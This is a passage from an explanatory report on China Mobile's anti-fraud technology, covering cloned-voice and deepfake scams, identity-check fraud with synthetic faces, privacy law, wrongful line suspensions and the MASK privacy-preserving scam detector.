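Researchers at China Mobile Internet Company worked on both audio models, and the company presented the function at a conference in November 2026, according to *中移互联网亮相2026移动网络大会* (中移互联网, 2026). The function may therefore use some of their research, though the conference account does not name the function's model.

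### Cloned voices

The audio models' scores don't measure how well they detect cloned voices. Every voice in TeleAntiFraud-28k is synthetic, in the honest calls as well as the scams, so a model that flagged all synthetic speech would flag every call. The introduction to *SAFE-QAQ* lists synthetic audio among scammers' tricks, but the model's instructions don't include judging whether a voice is real.

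Researchers building a clone detector would need recordings of real people and clones of the same people. They would also have to test it on phone-quality sound, because compression can remove the small flaws that such detectors rely on. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a call was a scam, because many legitimate calls use synthetic speech, including automated warning calls and calls answered by the AI assistant that China Mobile now offers customers.

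A model that recognises scam scripts could still stop some scams that use cloned voices, because a caller's claim to have crashed a car and need money within the hour is suspicious in any voice. But a daughter who really has crashed her car might use the same words, and her parent could mistake a clone of her voice for the real one. The model could not tell the two calls apart without another sign of fraud, such as a suspicious number.

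China Mobile can now show a verified identity on the screen for some calls, where customers previously saw only a number. This confirms which account is calling but doesn't examine the voice. It could expose a stranger who pretends to be a bank, though only on calls that go through the phone network.

### The 5 million yuan video call

The company's main example of a deepfake scam is a video call to a finance worker named Xiao Zhang. The caller imitated the face and voice of Zhang's boss, down to the pauses and favourite phrases, and asked for 5 million yuan for an urgent project. According to 财讯网, Diting detected the danger by examining "linked information", and police had the payment stopped before Zhang confirmed it.

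The article doesn't describe any analysis of the video or the voice. Diting can flag victims and suspect numbers without analysing the caller's face. The linked information might have been a suspect number or a connection to a known scam server, but 财讯网 doesn't specify this or explain how anyone established that the face was a deepfake.

If the call came through an encrypted messaging app, the carrier could not have checked the face anyway. It can see that the phone is connected to the app's servers, when the connection began and how much data goes each way. A long, steady flow in both directions suggests a video call. But the carrier can't read the picture or sound, and it often can't tell who is at the other end because the data passes through the app's servers. China Mobile carries the picture itself in video calls over its own network, so it could in principle examine those. The accounts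 of the June upgrade describe sharper video but no check for swapped faces.

The phone is a better place to look for a deepfake because it has to decrypt the picture to display it. The Chinese phone maker Honor offers such a check. During a video call, the phone shows a notification, and one tap starts a test that estimates the probability that the face has been swapped, according to Honor's *AI Face-Swapping Scam Protection, Ensuring Safety During Video Calls*. The instructions give no accuracy figures, and someone who trusts the face on the screen may not bother to tap.

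China Mobile's descriptions of Diting, its audio models and the calling upgrade mention no detector for fake voices or faces, or tests of one. The company may have such a detector elsewhere, for example among its Jiutian AI models. The Zhang case suggests that a carrier can sometimes do without one. Even a scammer who imitates the boss perfectly has to reach the victim and direct the money to an account, and either step can leave a trace. But a scammer with a new number, a new account and no known scam site would leave far less for Diting to find.

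### Synthetic faces that fool a machine

Criminals can also use deepfakes without showing them to a victim. In June 2026 police in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, broke up a group that used synthetic faces to pass real-name checks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). The group bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a person. It used AI to turn each photograph into a video of the person blinking and moving their head, as the checks require. Virtual camera software then fed the video to the app as if it came from the phone's camera.

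The group made more than 50,000 such videos, sold more than 80,000 verified accounts and earned over 600,000 yuan, according to *警惕远程操控手机、“AI换脸”诈骗！* (杭州网, 2026). That is about 7.5 yuan per account, so a scammer can probably buy a stranger's identity for very little.

These were accounts on social media and short-video apps, and ChinaTechNews reported that buyers used them to evade speech restrictions and to advertise illegal gambling and pornography sites. Telecom fraudsters could use such accounts to make first contact with victims. The reported case didn't involve phone lines, but carriers must also verify their customers' identities, and any carrier that lets people do this remotely by blinking at a camera could face the same attack. As well as checking the face for flaws, the carrier would need to confirm that the video came from a real camera.

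## What do these systems mean for privacy and for people wrongly flagged?

To find scammers and victims, China Mobile has to check data about many people who are neither. How much it learns about them depends on the method. An honest customer who is wrongly flagged can lose a phone line. The anti-fraud law gives the company stronger reasons to suspend a line than to restore one.

### What each method needs to know

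| Method | What the carrier examines | People it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking all overseas calls | Where a call comes from | Anyone with contacts abroad |
| Finding scam numbers | Call metadata, location, plan and identity records | Every subscriber |
| Finding likely victims | Calls received, sites contacted, call forwarding | Every subscriber in the areas covered |
| Filtering texts | Words, links and images | Senders and recipients |
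| Recognising scam talk | The sound of the conversation | Both people on the call |

The overseas block needs the least data, but it stops legitimate calls along with scams. Yang (2022) reported in *Text message default setting safer for users* that China Mobile's Zhejiang branch made the block the default in 2022. Customers had to text a code to the company to receive calls from abroad.

Call metadata can reveal private matters even if nobody listens to the calls, as when someone repeatedly phones a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer. A carrier can measure how often a number makes calls, and to how many different people, without an employee looking at who those people are. But its computers still have to process everyone's records to find the few unusual ones.

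The search for victims is more intrusive because it looks for people who have done nothing wrong. According to 财讯网, Diting closely monitors users' fraud-related browsing to find people whom scammers are deceiving. Identifying that browsing requires comparing visits with known or suspected scam sites, so the system has to check innocent visits too. China Mobile already does such checks on a large scale. It blocked 1.9 trillion visits to harmful websites of all kinds in 2025, according to its sustainability report, or about 1,900 for each mobile customer. Software probably attempted many of these visits without the user's knowledge.

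Privacy depends largely on whether the company immediately discards records of visits that match nothing or keeps them to look for patterns later. Diting must store some activity for a while, since it detected the Ningbo scam by recognising a sequence of steps. 财讯网 doesn't specify how long Diting keeps such data or how much of it the police receive with an alert.

### What the law allows

Article 40 of China's constitution protects the freedom and privacy of correspondence. It allows only the police or prosecutors, not carriers, to inspect communications, and only for national security or a criminal investigation. Inspections must follow procedures set by law.

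When reviewing the draft anti-fraud law, the constitution office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission acknowledged that some anti-fraud measures would inevitably conflict with the protection of personal information. Its review, *关于反电信网络诈骗法草案合宪性研究意见* (2023), also records a concern from the deliberations that the fight against fraud might infringe ordinary people's private communications.

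The lawmakers responded in fairly general terms. They added a reference to the constitution in Article 1, and a requirement in Article 5 that anti-fraud work follow the law and that everyone involved keep personal information confidential. The office concluded that these changes would help keep the law constitutional, but it did not examine any particular technology or discuss whether a computer that scans a text message is "inspecting" it. China Mobile could argue that scanning a message is not inspection if no person reads it, but that argument is weaker when the scan can lead to a police visit to someone's home.

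Article 29 of the anti-fraud law requires companies to follow the more specific rules in the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. The Chinese text of the privacy law, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), requires a company to have a clear and reasonable purpose, collect no more information than that purpose requires and choose the method that affects people least (Article 6). The company must also be open about how it uses the information (Article 7) and keep it accurate enough not to harm people (Article 8).

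Under Article 13, as translated by Creemers and Webster (2021) in *Translation*, a company may process personal information without consent when this is necessary to fulfil a legal duty or to protect someone's property in an emergency. China Mobile can therefore probably screen call metadata without asking, because the anti-fraud law requires it to monitor suspicious cards. Listening to calls would be harder to justify on these grounds, since no article requires it.

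The anti-fraud law also limits how banks reuse data more strictly than it limits carriers. Under Articles 16 and 18 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's text, banks may use the information they receive about customers' accounts and related risks only to fight fraud. They may use the location data they collect on abnormal customers for other purposes only if the customer agrees. The chapter on carriers has no such limit, so their customers must rely on the broader rules of the privacy law.

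### Who consents when a model listens?

*SAFE-QAQ* cites two safeguards in its ethical statement for the real calls its model screens: temporary numbers mask the real ones, and enterprises authorise all processing strictly for anti-fraud quality checks.

An enterprise's authorisation doesn't establish whether the people on the call agreed to the analysis. When a ride-hailing driver rings a passenger, the authorisation may come from the ride-hailing company, which isn't on the call. The company may have asked both people for permission in its terms of service, but the statement doesn't mention this. Someone who receives a call from a business they have never used won't have accepted its terms.

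Masking the number also leaves most of the private information in the recording, including both voices and any names, addresses or illnesses the speakers mention. The privacy law doesn't apply to anonymised information, but removing a passenger's number doesn't make a recording anonymous if she gives her name and address in it.

Customers can turn off the anti-fraud function in the June 2026 calling upgrade, but a customer who leaves it on can't consent for the other person on the call. The privacy risk would be much smaller if the phone did the analysis itself and kept no recording.

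### Surveillance and the case for it

Some criticism of Chinese anti-fraud technology concerns the police rather than the carriers. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that police had used the National Anti-Fraud Center app to identify and question people who had viewed overseas financial news sites. This isn't evidence that China Mobile's own systems flag people for reading foreign news, but a carrier can see which sites a phone contacts even if its owner has never installed the app. Customers can delete the app, but they can avoid China Mobile's network checks only by changing carrier, and the other carriers have the same legal duties.

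The risk also grows with the number of people the police contact. In 2023 police intervened in person 13.89 million times with people who might be falling for a scam, according to 每日新闻摘录's *被“误伤”后，他们期待：ai能否让反诈更精准？* (2026). If one in five of those interventions had been a mistake, the rate implied by China Mobile's 2018 figure for Tiandun, about 2.8 million would have been unnecessary. The real error rate may be quite different, since the alerts came from many systems. For most people a mistaken visit is only a nuisance, but it can frighten someone who has another reason to fear the police.

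The main argument for this monitoring is the harm it prevents. When Li Ning presented the draft law in 2021, he told legislators that telecom fraud had become the crime with the most cases, the largest losses and the most public anger, according to the published text of his speech. The constitution office added that fraudsters themselves violate privacy by stealing or buying personal information to choose their victims. Ms Chen in Ningbo would probably have lost more than a million yuan if nobody had been watching for signs of fraud. China Mobile also can't simply decline to take part, because it would risk fines or losing its licence.

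These are good reasons to look for fraud, but they don't justify every method equally. Blocking a known scam site protects people without anyone learning their names. Alerting the police identifies a particular person, so it needs stronger evidence and tighter limits on how the police use the information.

China Mobile promises in its 2025 report to collect customer information only where this is lawful and necessary. Critical operations on customer data need approval from more than one person, and the company logs and audits every operation that involves customer information. It reported no major data breach in 2025. These measures protect customers from leaks and from employees who misuse data, which matters because leaked data helps scammers. They don't address the objection that the company monitors too much, or limit what happens to the information after the police have it.

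### When an honest customer loses a line

A customer whose line looks abnormal has to pass a new identity check, often in a shop, or may lose the line. When the carrier cuts someone off, Article 32 requires it to tell them which documents they need to appeal, and to lift the restriction immediately if the appeal succeeds. The company that suspended the line also decides the appeal, and the law doesn't set a deadline for the decision.

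This process can go wrong even when the customer cooperates. On 6 July 2026 a China Mobile customer in Shanghai, Ms Luo, received a text about unusual activity on her number. She went to a shop, passed the check and got her line back, according to 红星新闻's *手机号被封号解除17分钟后再次被封，客服称只能销号* (2026). Seventeen minutes later the company cut her off again. Customer service told her she could only cancel the number, although she said the anti-fraud centre had found nothing wrong with it. Her line was still disconnected 12 weeks later, when 红星新闻 published her account.

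The shop's check confirmed her identity but didn't change whatever behaviour had triggered the alarm, which may explain the second suspension. Unless the model receives the result of a human review, it may flag the same line again.

An appeal can also require a customer to disclose what was said on a call, as happened at a rival carrier, China Telecom. On 5 June 2026, the carrier suspended a month-old number belonging to a Mr Cao in Puyang, Henan province, shortly after he had been on a business trip. He complained from his other number, which he had used for more than ten years, and two days later the carrier suspended that one too. His account manager denied that this was retaliation and blamed an "intelligent robot", according to 中华网's *男子出差后两手机号接连被封停 投诉维权反遭停机* (2026). The carrier restored the older line within about a day. To recover the newer one, Mr Cao had to explain in writing what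 he had discussed in a 38-second call to a company connected with his trip, although the system that flagged him may have used only metadata.

The police anti-fraud centre in Puyang told him it had not ordered either suspension. It suggested that carriers usually act because someone makes too many calls or uses words associated with fraud. The manager guessed that the cause was using the phone away from home. Customers can't prepare much of an appeal when they, the police and the carrier's own staff all have to guess why the service was suspended.

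Losing a number is also much more serious than it was when people used phones mainly to talk. In 2026, a court in Beijing's Tongzhou district ruled on a dispute between a man and the relative who had registered his number in her name in 2008. He had used it for almost 20 years and linked it to his bank cards, WeChat and Alipay. The judge, Li Shigang, held that a number is a public resource that users don't own, but that this man's close personal connection to it outweighed the registration. The court ordered the relative to transfer the number to him, as 孙 reported in *用了多年手机号 实名登记不是“我” 能要回吗？* (2026).

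Customers could use the ruling to argue that a lost number is worth more than the monthly fee. It doesn't establish what a carrier owes someone it cuts off by mistake, because it doesn't concern a suspension. It also points to a particular risk for people whose number is in a relative's name, since they can't pass an identity check alone even if they use the phone honestly.

The penalties in the anti-fraud law may encourage too many suspensions. Carriers can be fined for doing too little, but no article sets a fine for suspending an innocent customer's line or handling an appeal slowly. A customer can sue if the carrier broke the law, but few people would go to court over a phone line. Article 24 of the privacy law also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and refuse to have a machine alone make it. A suspension that cuts someone off from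 their bank would seem to qualify.

China Mobile's Yunnan branch has cut its number of anti-fraud models by more than 40% since 2025, and by the end of the year it was suspending 80% fewer lines a day than at the peak, according to 吉 and 管. They don't explain the fall, which could mean fewer mistakes, less fraud or a higher threshold for suspending a line. The branch had also shut down 1.3 million numbers in 2024, so there may have been fewer suspicious lines left to find.

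Better precision alone probably can't explain the 80% fall in suspensions. Suppose the platform still caught as many fraudulent lines as before and its precision rose from 80% to 87.5%, which is one reading of the 7.5% gain the branch reported. Suspensions would then fall by about 9%. A gain of 7.5 percentage points would cut them by 80% only if precision had started below 2%, which would mean that almost every suspension had been a mistake.

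Restricting suspicious lines instead of shutting them down would reduce the harm from mistakes, even if the models didn't improve. In 2025 China Mobile stopped shutting down lines over commercial advertising and began restricting their calls and texts instead. The company says average daily complaints fell by 70.16%, but doesn't specify who was complaining. China Mobile could treat suspected fraud the same way when the evidence is weak, for example by limiting how many new numbers a line can call in a day. This would remove most of the line's value to a scammer but still let an ordinary customer receive calls and bank codes.

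### Removing personal details before a model reads a call

Researchers in Hong Kong have tested a less intrusive way to analyse calls. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) proposes MASK, which is not a China Mobile product. Users choose how much personal detail the phone removes from a call's transcript, and a large language model in the cloud then checks whether the rest looks like a scam.

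The researchers tried four methods on transcripts of real Chinese calls, both scams and honest ones:

- Masking replaces each name, phone number or address with a label for its type, such as "NAME".
- Summarising uses a small language model on the phone to write a short account of the call without personal details.
- Keyword counting sends only the number of times that certain telltale words occur.
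- Detail counting sends only the number of names, places, account numbers and so on.

Four large models then judged the results:

| What the cloud model received | Personal details removed | F1 score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0% | 96–98 |
| Masked transcript | 100% | 94–98 |
| Summary | 90.3% | 84–88 |
| Keyword counts | 100% | 48–82 |
| Detail counts | 100% | 11–18 |

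Masking reduces accuracy very little because a scam depends more on the story than on the names in it. A model can detect a fake police officer's demand for a transfer to a "safe account" even when the victim's name is masked. The counts remove the story as well, which leaves the models little information for detecting a scam.

The 100% score for masking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers checked for remaining details with the same kind of software that had removed them. A name that the software failed to recognise would not be counted at all. A masked transcript can also reveal a debt or an illness, and a friend might still recognise the speaker from the story.

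The test also appears to have been small. Judging by its scores, it used about 50 scam calls and 50 honest ones, so each scam missed lowers recall by two percentage points. For one model, Qwen2.5-Max, masking reduced precision from 100% to 89%, which would mean about six false alarms among the 50 honest calls.

To use this design, China Mobile would have to give up either audio analysis or some of the speaker's privacy. Its audio models rely on the sound of a call, but MASK's tests used only text. Sending the original audio as well would reveal the speaker's voice and any names in the recording.

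The most private option is to run the detection entirely on the phone, so that no part of the call leaves it. Wang and colleagues tested two small models that could run on a phone. The better one caught every scam in the test, but only 70% of the calls it flagged were scams, even though scams made up about half of the test calls. Small models have improved since 2025, so a phone might now do better.
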